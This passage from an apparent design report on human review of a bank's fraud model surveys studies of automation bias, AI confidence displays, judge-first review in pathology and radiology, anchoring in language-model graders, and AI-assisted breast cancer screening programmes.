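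The label may have mattered more here because participants saw the AI's verdict before giving their own. In the experiments with incomes and puzzles, people had already committed to an answer when they saw the confidence level, and a weak signal gave them little reason to change it.

### Effects on people's own confidence

A displayed confidence level can also change how sure people feel about their own judgments. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, had 270 people each make 120 income guesses like those in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. Participants worked alone on the first 40, with an AI on the next 40 and alone again on the last 40. The AI's accuracy and average confidence were both 80%. In every case, they rated their confidence in their own answer before they saw the AI's.

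While participants worked with the AI, their average confidence moved closer to 80%, rising for some and falling for others. After the AI was gone, it was still closer to 80% than at the start. Their accuracy stayed at about 64% throughout, so the change was harmful for most of them. During the middle stage, 201 of the 270 were more confident than their accuracy justified but less confident than the AI, and moving further towards the AI made them even more overconfident. More accurate people were slightly more confident than others at the start, but there was no detectable link between accuracy and confidence in the later stages.

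In one version of the experiment, participants also made a final decision after seeing the AI's advice. Their average confidence in these decisions was within about 3 points of the AI's, compared with about 8 points for their first answers. Moving closer to the AI's confidence may be reasonable here, because someone who adopts the answer of an AI that is right 80% of the time has good reason to be about 80% sure. The lasting change in how people rated their unaided answers is harder to justify.

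Telling participants the right answer after each guess weakened the AI's effect on their confidence, which in the last stage was not significantly closer to the AI's than at the start. A bank can't easily give reviewers such prompt feedback, because it often learns only weeks later that a payment it cleared was fraudulent, and it may never learn whether one it blocked was.

No group in Li and colleagues' study made all 120 guesses without the AI, so some of the change in people's confidence could come from practice. Everyone also saw an AI with the same average confidence. A comparison with an AI that averaged 60%, as the bank's model does on escalated payments, would show whether people's confidence follows the AI's stated confidence. If it does, the bank's reviewers could come to doubt sound judgments. They would also find it harder to use the model's score well, because they need to know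 which of their own judgments are weak.

Two other studies found that the AI's confidence in a case affects how sure people are of their final answer. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people rated their confidence at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared ways of marking uncertainty in a language model's answers. A single uncertainty level for the whole answer made people less sure of their own conclusions. Marking the uncertainty of individual words or word fragments did not have this effect. It made people agree with the AI more often but did not help them detect its errors.

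### Words and percentages

The bank could replace "55%" with a phrase such as "low confidence". In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) compared words with percentages in an experiment with 5,151 American adults. Each person saw one chatbot answer about gardening, physics or medication. Some answers were labelled high or low confidence, some showed a figure of 85% or 30%, and the rest had a different cue or none.

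People trusted the chatbot slightly more when they saw a verbal label than when they saw a percentage (by about 0.13 standard deviations), but this difference disappeared once they learned whether the answer was right. Across all the formats, they also rated high-confidence answers as only slightly more accurate than low-confidence ones (3.77 versus 3.62 out of 5). These are impressions of a single screenshot with nothing at stake, so they are weak evidence of how trained reviewers would decide. The participants also saw no confidence figures near 50%.

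The researchers' interviews with eight chatbot users are more useful to a designer because they showed that people understand "confidence" differently. Some took 85% to mean an 85% chance that the answer was right, while others thought it meant that 85% of the answer was right. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings mid-interview. Most preferred percentages because they seemed more exact, although percentages led to the least trust in the experiment.

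Verbal labels have a similar problem, since someone must decide what to call each number. Fregosi and colleagues note that some researchers have treated 75% as high confidence and others as medium. The right word also depends on the question. When a reviewer must choose between fraud and a legitimate payment, 55% confidence is little better than a coin toss, but it is far better than guessing on a puzzle with five possible answers. If the bank called 55% "low confidence", its reviewers might dismiss the recommendation almost every time, as people did with the puzzles. Zhang and colleagues' wording avoids some of the confusion. Reviewers who read "On payments like this one, the model is right 55 times out of 100" at least know what the number measures.

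### Language models as reviewers

An earlier score can also influence a reviewer that is a language model. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models grade 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. The texts were summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual answers, all of moderate to good quality. Some prompts contained only the task, the text and the grading criteria. Others also said that the text was a revision, and some of these added an attempt number and a "prior score". The researchers drew that score at random from values below 4, so it carried no information about the text.

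The researchers made 192,000 calls to the models and compared grades given with all the extra details to grades given with none. Seven of the eight models graded more harshly with the details. The table shows four of the eight. The standardised effect is the change in grade divided by the typical spread of the grades.

| Model | Change in average grade | Standardised effect |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −0.44 |
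| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −0.67 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −0.71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | −0.02 |

The share of texts that passed fell by 22 percentage points with Claude 4.5 Sonnet and by 14 with GPT-4.1. The effect was weakest for code reviews. All eight models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

On one piece of creative writing that was examined more closely, GPT-4.1's average grade fell from 5.00 to 4.36 after it saw a failing prior score, and a prior score of 1.0 had almost the same effect as 3.9. GPT-4.1 seems to have taken the score simply as a sign that the piece had failed before, much as people near the middle of the lie-detection scale seem to have responded to which side the AI was on. On one summary, however, higher prior scores led to higher grades. Because every prior score was a failing one, the experiment can't show whether a high score would have raised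 grades in the same way.

Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 on 441 human-labeled marketing messages that an older model had sorted into three categories. The older model had got 222 wrong. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these without seeing the older model's label and 11.3% when it saw it. For the other 219, the researchers replaced the older model's correct label with a wrong one. Seeing the wrong label lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy on these messages from 76.3% to 68.5%, and GPT-4.1 switched to that label on 10.2% of the messages it had classified correctly without it.

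These tests measure only the harm from wrong labels. On the 222 messages, GPT-4.1 got about 23 fewer right when it saw the older model's label. But without seeing the labels, it got 52 of the other 219 messages wrong, and the older model's real labels for those were right. Showing the labels would have improved overall accuracy if it had corrected more than 23 of those 52 errors.

Telling GPT-4.1 to disregard the earlier judgment prevented the loss of accuracy on the 219 messages but didn't reduce the effect on the grade of a summary. Telling it to reason step by step made that effect larger. Leaving the earlier score out of the prompt is more reliable, and it is easier to blind a language model than a member of staff, who can't forget a score after seeing it. The bank could have the model judge a payment without the score and then again with the score in a separate call.

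## Judging first and seeing the AI's answer afterwards: pathologists

When reviewers judge a case before seeing the model's answer, the bank should get an independent verdict to check the model against and a final decision that also draws on the model's information. How well this works depends on whether and how reviewers change their first answer after seeing the model's.

### Estimating tumour cells twice

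In a study published in March 2026, Rosbach and colleagues compared people's estimates with and without an AI's advice. They recruited 28 people who work with tissue samples, 25 of them pathologists, and more than half had over 15 years' experience. For each of 20 images, the participants estimated what percentage of the cells were tumour cells. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation if too few of the cells come from the tumour. Direct DNA sequencing needs at least 25% tumour cells. Counting cells takes too long for routine work, so pathologists judge by eye, and their estimates often differ widely.

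Participants first estimated all 20 images alone. Two weeks later, they saw the same images again with the AI's estimate, a picture of the cells it had detected and some example images meant to explain its reasoning. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI was a working model that detected cells very accurately in about half the images and made substantial errors in the rest.

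The study recorded the pathologists' answers for every image before and after they saw the AI's estimate. It was not quite judge-first review, because they had given their first answers two weeks earlier and saw the AI's estimate together with the image in the second round.

With the AI, the average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. The results were less encouraging for the decision that depends on the estimate, whether a sample is above or below 25%. In 67 of the 560 AI-assisted estimates, participants switched to the AI's side of that line. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 cases and introduced one in 38. The average error can still fall when this happens, because correcting an estimate from 80% to 60% removes a large error without changing the decision, while wrongly moving from 27% to 23% changes the decision but adds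 only a small error.

Rosbach and colleagues count the 38 reversals as automation bias and put its rate at 7% of all assisted estimates. That total includes estimates where the AI was right or the participant had already been wrong, so the rate was higher than 7% when the participant had been right and the AI was wrong. But someone who estimates 27% one day may well estimate 23% two weeks later without any AI. A group that did both rounds unaided would have shown how many reversals to expect anyway.

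### Weight of advice

Psychologists measure how far people move towards advice with a simple ratio:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Suppose a pathologist first estimates 30%, sees an AI estimate of 50% and settles on 40%. The weight given to the AI's advice is (40 − 30) / (50 − 30) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means the pathologist ignored the advice, 1 means they adopted it completely, and a negative weight means they moved away from it. The ratio is undefined if the advice equals the first estimate and erratic if the two are close. For example, someone who goes from 48% to 52% after advice of 50% has a weight of 2.

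To avoid such values, Rosbach and colleagues divided the distance people moved by that distance plus the distance remaining to the advice. This also gives 0.5 in the example, but it ignores direction. A pathologist who went from 30% down to 20% despite advice of 50% would have a weight of −0.5 by the usual formula and 0.25 by theirs. The average weight by their formula was 0.51. A regression that kept the direction gave similar results, with a weight of 0.44 for the AI's estimate and 0.55 for the participant's own first estimate. The 0.51 and 0.44 are both well above the 0.3 that people typically give to advice.

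A high weight is not an error in itself. If 50% of the cells really are tumour cells, the pathologist who moved from 30% to 40% halved the error and should have gone further. If the true figure is 30%, the same move spoiled a perfect estimate. To show that a weight is too high, researchers need the true values for many cases, so that they can work out how large each party's errors are and how far those errors coincide. If neither party is biased and their errors are unrelated, the best weight for the advice is

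s² / (s² + a²),

where s is the typical size (standard deviation) of the person's errors and a that of the adviser's. Equally good parties deserve equal weight. If the adviser's errors are twice as large, the best weight is 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2, and someone who gives it 0.5 is relying on it far too much. Shared errors lower the figure further. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two sets of errors, that adviser deserves no weight at all.

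Rosbach and colleagues had the true percentages but did not calculate a best weight. They compared images on which the AI was closer to the truth than the participant's first estimate with images on which it was further away. Participants gave the AI a weight of 0.74 when it was closer and 0.30 when it was further away. They seem to have recognised poor advice to some extent, but still moved towards it. Some of the difference may have nothing to do with the AI. Where the AI was closer, the participant's first estimate was often unusually poor, so a second estimate would tend to be nearer the truth, and therefore nearer the AI's answer, even without advice.

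The bank could do the full calculation if its reviewers recorded a probability of fraud before and after seeing the score, and if it later learned which payments were fraudulent. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a review of AI for examining thyroid lumps, recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, and counting changes for the worse as well as for the better.

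### Time pressure and experience

Reversals were equally frequent with and without the countdown, at 19 of 280 estimates in each condition. The reversed estimates were further from the truth under the countdown (27.8 points compared with 19.4), but with so few cases and such a wide spread, chance could easily explain the difference. The evidence that participants relied more on the AI when hurried is stronger, since its average weight rose from 0.48 to 0.54, which was statistically significant. Pressure in a laboratory, as in a bank, usually comes from the length of the queue and not from a clock on each case, so the effect there could differ.

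More experienced participants gave the AI less weight. The weight fell by about 0.06 with each step up through four bands of experience, from under 5 years to over 15, though only two people were in the lowest band. Rosbach and colleagues point out that experienced staff may also neglect good advice, so a lower weight is not always an improvement.

Experienced readers are at risk too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists saw what they believed was an AI's rating of each mammogram. When that rating was wrong, the share of mammograms they rated correctly fell from 82% to 46% among the most experienced and from 80% to 20% among the least experienced.

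### Does judging first beat seeing the AI at once?

All of Rosbach and colleagues' participants went through the same two rounds, with no second group following a different order, so the study can't show whether one order is better.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, compared the two orders with 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet-care company Mars. Eleven saw an AI's findings together with each X-ray, and eight saw them only after recording their own. The groups were matched on experience, though the paper does not describe the assignment as random. All 19 examined 40 dog X-rays, most of them difficult, and marked which of 33 possible findings were present. The AI gave a confidence figure for each finding and flagged those at 60% or more.

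Radiologists who saw the AI's answer at once agreed with it slightly more often than those who judged first, on 91% of findings compared with 89%. The difference was largest around the 60% confidence line. Those who saw the AI at once marked 20% of findings just below the line as present and 48% of those just above it, a jump of 28 points. In the judge-first group, the jump was 15 points (from 25% to 40%). That group hardly changed its answers after seeing the flags, so its jump probably came mostly from the X-rays themselves. Showing the flag from the start would then account for roughly the other 13 points. This suggests that a threshold label has its own effect on reviewers, even when the exact number is beside it.

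The order made no significant difference to accuracy, which was 91% for those who saw the AI's answer at once and 90% for those who judged first. Both figures overstate the groups' skill, because only 7% of findings were present and a radiologist who marked nothing would have scored 93%. On the findings with the most reliable answers, people who saw the AI's answer at once did better when it was right (96% compared with 94%) and worse when it was wrong (62% compared with 66%). At those rates, judging first gives higher accuracy only if the AI is right less than two thirds of the time. The bank's model is right on 60% of escalated payments, so judging first would give higher accuracy, but by less than half a percentage point.

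In a randomized experiment, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 online workers to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in pictures of meals and replace it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of meals. Some participants saw its suggestion immediately. Others had to answer, click a button or wait 30 seconds before seeing it. The researchers pooled the last three designs, which did not differ significantly from one another.

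| | Suggestion shown at once | Answer first, ask or wait | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 56% | 57% | 42% |
| Right ingredient, AI wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | – |

The three designs reduced over-reliance without removing it, and overall accuracy hardly changed. People must therefore have lost about as many correct answers on the meals the AI got right as they gained on the meals it got wrong. Judging from the table, their accuracy on the meals the AI got right fell from about 72% to 67%. If the AI had been right on only 60% of meals and people had behaved in the same way, overall accuracy would have been about 5 points higher with the three designs than without them. As in the DeepMind study, the more cautious design is better suited to a queue of escalated cases.

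Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, varied when 70 American doctors consulted an AI while diagnosing up to six written cases in an hour. The researchers randomised whole sessions of up to five doctors. In some sessions, doctors consulted a specially instructed version of GPT-4 from the start. In the others, they first answered using ordinary reference sources, then pasted their answers into the system and revised them after reading its analysis.

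The doctors scored 85% when they saw the AI's answer first and 82% when they saw it second, compared with 75% for the answers they gave before consulting it. The 3-point difference between the orders was not significant. But doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points, on the final diagnosis and the next steps for the patient.

There are two reasons not to carry this result over to the bank. First, GPT-4 scored 87% on its own, well above the unaided doctors, so whichever order made them follow it more closely would tend to help. The bank's reviewers, however, are better than the model on the cases they see. Second, the doctor's diagnoses seem to have influenced the AI when it went second, although its instructions were to disregard them. In a sample of its answers, its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases, compared with 3%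 when it went first, so it had less to add. A fraud score calculated before the reviewer opens the payment avoids this problem, but an assistant that reads the reviewer's notes would not.

Judging first does not stop people from making bad revisions. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people reading X-rays, measured their accuracy before and after they saw an AI's output. Accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong, or by 9.6 points among students. At these rates, revising improves overall accuracy if the AI is right more than about a quarter of the time, or 42% of the time for students. Some of the gain may have come from looking at the image again.

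### Extra time

The evidence is mixed on whether judging first takes longer. In Fogliato and colleagues' study, radiologists took about 190 seconds per X-ray in either order. Those who judged first rated the AI lower for speeding up their work (2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.2 for those who saw its answer first). They also found it useful on fewer images (17%, compared with 36%), but this difference was not significant. In Everett and colleagues' study, doctors took 688 seconds per case when they judged first and 631 when they saw the AI's answer first. The difference was significant, at 92 seconds, only when the researchers excluded six people who had not followed the instructions.

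*Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* pools earlier studies and estimates that, for lung scans, showing the AI's output after the first reading adds about 78 seconds per scan, while showing it from the start saves about 11 seconds. Neither figure was statistically significant. A bank could limit the added time by showing the model's output only when it contradicts the reviewer's verdict. German breast screening uses this kind of alert after a first reading.

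### Attachment to the first answer

The eight radiologists who judged first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, about 5% of those that differed from the AI's. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that reopening a finished case takes effort and interrupts the work. Pride may also discourage people from changing their answers. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), people answered first and could revise when an AI disagreed. Making them more concerned about their image reduced how often they followed the AI by 4.5 percentage points. Participants knew the AI was right 85% of the time, but the answers they kept were right only about 25% of the time.

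Other doctors revise readily. In *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026), five junior specialists reconsidered their diagnoses of hard hormonal disorders after reading an AI's analysis. When their first diagnosis was wrong and the AI suggested a different one, they corrected their mistake 35% to 47% of the time. The AI was right 57% of the time, compared with 35% for the specialists, and it gave an argument for one diagnosis, whereas the radiologists saw a red triangle beside each of several findings. At the bank, some reluctance to revise would do no harm, since a reviewer who never revised would still be right 70% of the time.

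Because the first verdict is independent, the bank can also have a different reviewer settle disagreements with the model. In the earlier example, reviewer and model agree on 54 of 100 payments and are right on 42 of them. Suppose the bank sends the other 46 to a second reviewer who works blind, is also right 70% of the time and makes unrelated errors. That reviewer gets about 32 right, which brings the total to 74, compared with 70 for the first reviewer alone, but requires 46 extra reviews. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a reanalysis of earlier experiments, likewise reports that combining independent human and AI judgments improves accuracy.

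Reviewers can also read too much into agreement with the AI. Skin specialists and family doctors interviewed for *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers* often preferred to consult AI after making up their own minds, and valued it mainly as confirmation. At the bank, reviewers should be only a little more confident when the model agrees with them, because verdicts that match its recommendation are right 78% of the time (42 out of 54), compared with 70% for all verdicts.

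### Hasty first answers

Reviewers who know they will see the model's answer may stop taking care over their own. The bank would then be paying for an extra step that produces verdicts too careless to check the model against. Direct tests of this are hard to find, but Everett and colleagues' trial is somewhat reassuring. The doctors in it knew they would consult the AI after answering, yet their first answers scored 75%, about the same as the median of 74% among doctors without AI in an earlier trial with the same cases. However, these doctors were paid volunteers in a supervised one-hour session and were told to put quality before quantity, while staff with a long queue have more reason to hurry.

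First answers can also change even when people try just as hard. In Noti and Chen's experiment, people who always received an algorithm's estimate after giving their own almost stopped predicting zero risk. To detect either problem, the bank could tell reviewers before some randomly chosen payments that they won't see the model's output. If their verdicts on those payments are slower and more accurate than their first verdicts on other payments, expecting a chance to revise is making them careless.

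## Breast screening programmes that show or delay the AI's verdict

Twelve German breast-screening sites have used a form of judge-first review in everyday practice. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the PRAIM study at these sites, which covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists. Two radiologists independently read each woman's breast X-rays (mammograms). If either found them suspicious, both discussed the case with a senior colleague at a consensus conference, which decided whether to recall the woman for more tests.

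### Verdicts only where the AI was confident

The AI system, Vara MG, calculates a score for each examination but doesn't display it. Radiologists who used its software saw a verdict only for examinations with scores at either end of the scale.

| AI's assessment | Share of examinations | What radiologists saw |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly unsuspicious | 57% | A "normal" tag in the worklist, before they opened the images |
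| Neither | 42% | No verdict |
| Highly suspicious | 1.5% | Nothing at first, then an alert marking the suspicious area if they called the images unsuspicious |

The middle row is the closest match to a queue of escalated cases, although radiologists also read the examinations that the AI was sure about. They knew something about the AI's opinion of the middle group, because a missing tag meant that the AI had not found the images clearly normal. Radiologists found cancer in about 14 of every 1,000 untagged examinations and about 1 of every 5,800 tagged ones, so a missing tag was a warning. The rate in the middle group alone was below 14 per 1,000, because the untagged examinations also include the highly suspicious ones.

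At least one of the two radiologists used the AI software in 260,739 examinations. The AI rated 3,959 of these highly suspicious. No alert appeared for 1,726 of them because the radiologist had already called the images suspicious. The other 2,233 set off an alert, and radiologists changed their verdict on 1,077 of those (48%). The consensus conferences recalled 541 of these women, and 204 had breast cancer, about one for every 11 alerts.

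By comparison, the veterinary radiologists who judged first changed only about 5% of the answers on which they disagreed with an AI. The German radiologists may have been readier to reconsider because an alert appeared in fewer than 1% of examinations, and people in Noti and Chen's experiment followed rare advice more closely than constant advice. They may also have been readier because a missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary discussion with colleagues.

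Eisemann and colleagues write that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. That is probably true of most of them, but the other radiologist may have spotted some. Nobody yet knows how many cancers were among the 1,156 alerts that radiologists rejected. The researchers plan to use two to three years of follow-up to find out.

### What the "normal" tag may have changed

Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged examinations, 30 on those without a verdict and 99 on those in the alert group. The tag may have made them faster, but clearly normal images are also quicker to read. The researchers could not measure reading times without the AI software, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

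There is better evidence on whether the tag made radiologists miss cancers. The AI also assessed the 201,079 examinations in the control group, where neither radiologist used its software to write the report. This allows a rough comparison of examinations that the AI considered normal, with and without the tag on display:

| Examinations the AI considered normal | AI software used | AI software not used |
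|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent to a consensus conference | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Recalled | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |

Radiologists using the software found 20 cancers in these examinations, but would have found about 36 at the control group's rate. The difference of 16 is about as large as chance could plausibly produce, and is much smaller than the 204 cancers found after alerts. Radiologists using the software also sent tagged examinations to a conference as often as the control group did, which doesn't suggest that they cleared them without proper review. Eisemann and colleagues speculate that the tag reduces needless recalls by exploiting automation bias, but these unadjusted figures show no reduction.

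The comparison is imperfect because radiologists chose when to use the software. Some looked at the tags in its worklist, read the "normal" examinations there, and then switched to their usual software for the rest. They switched partly because the usual software had a better zoom, and partly because marking up suspicious images for a conference was easier when everyone used the same program.

The same habit distorts the overall results, because it left the control group with more than its share of suspicious examinations. The researchers adjusted for this by weighting examinations according to who read them and whether the AI considered them normal. After adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it, a statistically significant rise of 17.6%. They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with the AI and 38.3 without it, a difference that was not significant.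 The adjustment changed the results considerably, as the raw detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0 and the raw recall rates 44.5 and 38.4. As a check, the researchers applied the method to a comparison in which the AI could have had no effect, and found almost no effect.

The 204 cancers that followed alerts amount to 0.8 per 1,000 women, close to the adjusted gain of 1.0. The delayed alert therefore probably accounts for most of the gain. More than half of the gain, 0.6 per 1,000, was in ductal carcinoma in situ, an early cancer confined to the milk ducts. Some of these cancers would never have caused harm, so finding them can lead to needless treatment.

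Radiologists added little by reading the examinations that the AI tagged "normal". When Eisemann and colleagues recalculated the results as if nobody had read those examinations, detection was still 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recalls were 15% lower. On these figures, a programme that trusts the AI enough to display "normal" could consider letting it clear those examinations without a radiologist, as the hypothetical bank lets its model clear payments that score below 0.3.

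### A Swedish trial that showed the score first

In MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden, radiologists saw the AI's score before they looked at the images. The AI, Transpara, gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. This score appeared both in the worklist and on the monitor with the images (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). For scores of 8 or more, the AI also marked suspicious areas and scored each one. The software hid these marks at first, and radiologists were told to turn them on only at the end of their reading.

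The trial's organisers also told radiologists to recall every woman in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. This made the AI's verdict the default, which goes well beyond displaying a score.

The score also determined how many radiologists read each examination, with one for scores of 1 to 9 and two for a score of 10. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination without AI. The trial's earlier safety report, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023), adds that the second radiologist could see the first one's assessment, as is usual in that region. A second reader could therefore be anchored by a colleague as well as by the AI.

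A Transpara score is a ranking, not a probability. The makers set the scale so that about a tenth of examinations fall at each level, so most women who score 10 are healthy. In earlier studies of the same version, cited by Lång and colleagues, 87% to 90% of the cancers found at screening were in that top tenth. If the same was true in the trial, screening found cancer in about 6% of the women who scored 10. A radiologist who read "10 out of 10" as near-certain cancer would be badly misled, though specialists who use the scale every day would soon learn what it means.

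*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the trial's final results for about 106,000 women. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of the last one. Sensitivity is the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that screening found. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom screening cleared. The detection rates and the number of readings in the table come from Hernström and colleagues.

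| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant. Although the fall in interval cancers was not, the trial met its aim of showing that the AI workflow was not substantially worse on that measure.

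Most of the rise in sensitivity came from finding more cancers at screening. Radiologists found 338 with the AI and 262 without it, while the rates in the table imply about 82 interval cancers with the AI and 93 without it. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%, so the extra cancers found at screening account for about two thirds of the improvement. Some of them would probably have been found at a later screening, and others might never have caused harm.

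### Why neither study isolates the effect of visibility

Both studies compared a whole AI workflow with ordinary reading. In the Swedish trial, the AI group differed from the control group in the number of readers, the visible score, the delayed marks and the instruction to recall the top 1%. Fewer readers are unlikely to find more cancers, so the gain probably came from something radiologists saw or were told. The trial doesn't show which part mattered, or whether radiologists would have done better if the score, like the marks, had stayed hidden until they finished reading.

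PRAIM introduced the tag and the alert together, in new software that radiologists could use or ignore. No group saw the AI's verdict on highly suspicious images from the start, so the benefit of delaying it is unknown. No group saw the AI's score for the uncertain 42% either, so the study lacks the comparison that matters most for escalated cases, between showing the score and hiding it.

To measure the effect of visibility alone, a programme would have to run the AI on every examination, route them all by the same rule and decide at random which radiologists see its output. Neither study met all three conditions. PRAIM ran the AI on every examination without randomising, and the Swedish trial did not run it on the images of its randomised control group.

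The ScreenTrustCAD study in Stockholm shows that an AI can help even when radiologists don't see its verdict during their first reading. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each examination without access to the AI's results. An examination that the AI scored above a set threshold went to a consensus conference even if neither radiologist had selected it. The radiology news site AuntMinnie reports the results for 55,581 women. The two radiologists flagged 250 of the 269 cancers found, and the AI flagged the other 19. One radiologist and the AI together flagged 261.

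The bank could copy this arrangement by having reviewers judge payments without seeing the model's score, then asking a colleague to review any payment where the verdict and the score disagree. But disagreement is common on escalated payments, so this would add much more work than it does in breast screening, where the AI and both radiologists agree that most women are healthy.

### Experiments with wrong suggestions

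Reader studies, in which radiologists assess old images with known outcomes, can directly test the effect of a wrong suggestion. The previous section mentioned the best-known one on mammograms, a study of 27 radiologists by Dratsch and colleagues. Each suggestion was a BI-RADS category, the standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks. *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, reports that wrong suggestions reduced accuracy at every level of expertise, most of all among the least experienced radiologists.

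The size of the drop probably overstates the harm. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the AI was simulated and that 12 of its 40 suggestions were wrong. The experiment compared wrong suggestions with right ones, not with no suggestion, so part of the drop comes from losing good advice. RSNA reports that Dratsch proposed showing the probability of each output as one remedy. The logic-puzzle experiment suggests that this would help when the AI's wrong answers come with low confidence and make matters worse when they come with high confidence.

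A newer study, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), tracked the eye movements of ten readers from Britain's national screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, read them again with a commercial AI that marked any area scoring at least 10 out of 100. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI was right on only 32 of the 60, a slightly lower rate than the bank's model achieves on escalated payments.

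Fourteen of the women had cancers that the AI missed. The median reader caught 71% of these alone but only 39% with the AI. This looks like the omission errors in Skitka's flight simulator, where students missed problems that the aid had not flagged. The readers' eyes also settled on fewer points per second when the AI had missed the cancer (0.44 compared with 0.47). *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes the researchers, who take this as a sign of less searching. But a 6% decrease seems too small to explain such a large drop in detection, and some readers may have looked at the cancer and dismissed it.

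Oddly, the AI's false alarms seemed to help readers. They correctly cleared 14 healthy women whom the AI had wrongly marked 21% of the time when working alone and 39% of the time with the AI, possibly because the marks carried low scores. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a healthy woman's images on which the AI had marked three areas, with scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers wanted to recall her when working alone, but only two did after seeing the marks. They may have found a score of 35% reassuring, although the marks were meant as warnings.

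The second reading itself may also explain some of the change. Everyone first read the images without AI, and readers who recall fewer women on a second reading catch fewer cancers and clear more healthy women. The study had no group that read the images twice without AI, so the effect of the second reading can't be separated from the effect of the AI. The readers also had little experience with this kind of AI.

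False alarms did mislead less experienced readers in a study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in an artery, with and without AI. When the AI wrongly reported one, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 23% of readings, down from 63% without AI. The share fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% among very experienced ones. Each group made only 30 such readings, but the pattern matches Dratsch and colleagues' finding that inexperienced radiologists are the easiest to mislead.

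Studies that include a disproportionate number of AI errors provide little evidence about whether an AI helps on balance. In a 2025 eye-tracking study, 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. RSNA reports that they were better at telling the two groups apart with AI support, with no clear change in sensitivity, specificity or reading time. Hall (2025) adds that they looked longer at the areas with lesions. A tendency to look where the AI points could explain both this result and the missed cancers in Taib and colleagues' experiment.

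AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes another study, which compared showing the AI's rating before and after radiologists made their own decision. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, and the researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. Without explanations from the AI, radiologists followed the altered rating in about 36% of cases when they saw it first, and revised their own decision towards it in about 34% when they saw it second. The two measures are not identical, but they give little reason to think that delay alone protects radiologists from plausible errors. PRAIM had a further safeguard, because accepting its alert led to a discussion with colleagues before any recall.

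### Images that are hard for both the AI and radiologists

PRAIM gave radiologists no verdict on images where the AI was uncertain, which are probably also the ones radiologists most need help with. Verboom and colleagues studied AI uncertainty using 41,469 Dutch examinations from 2003 to 2018, which pairs of radiologists had originally read without the AI they tested. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) reports that this AI produced a probability of cancer and a separate estimate of its own uncertainty. The researchers added the uncertainty estimate because such models tend to be overconfident, so the probability alone is a poor guide to when they are wrong.

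The AI was certain about 38% of the examinations. A simulation used its decision for those and the radiologists' original decision for the rest. This approach found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 6.7 when two radiologists read every examination, and recalled about the same number of women.

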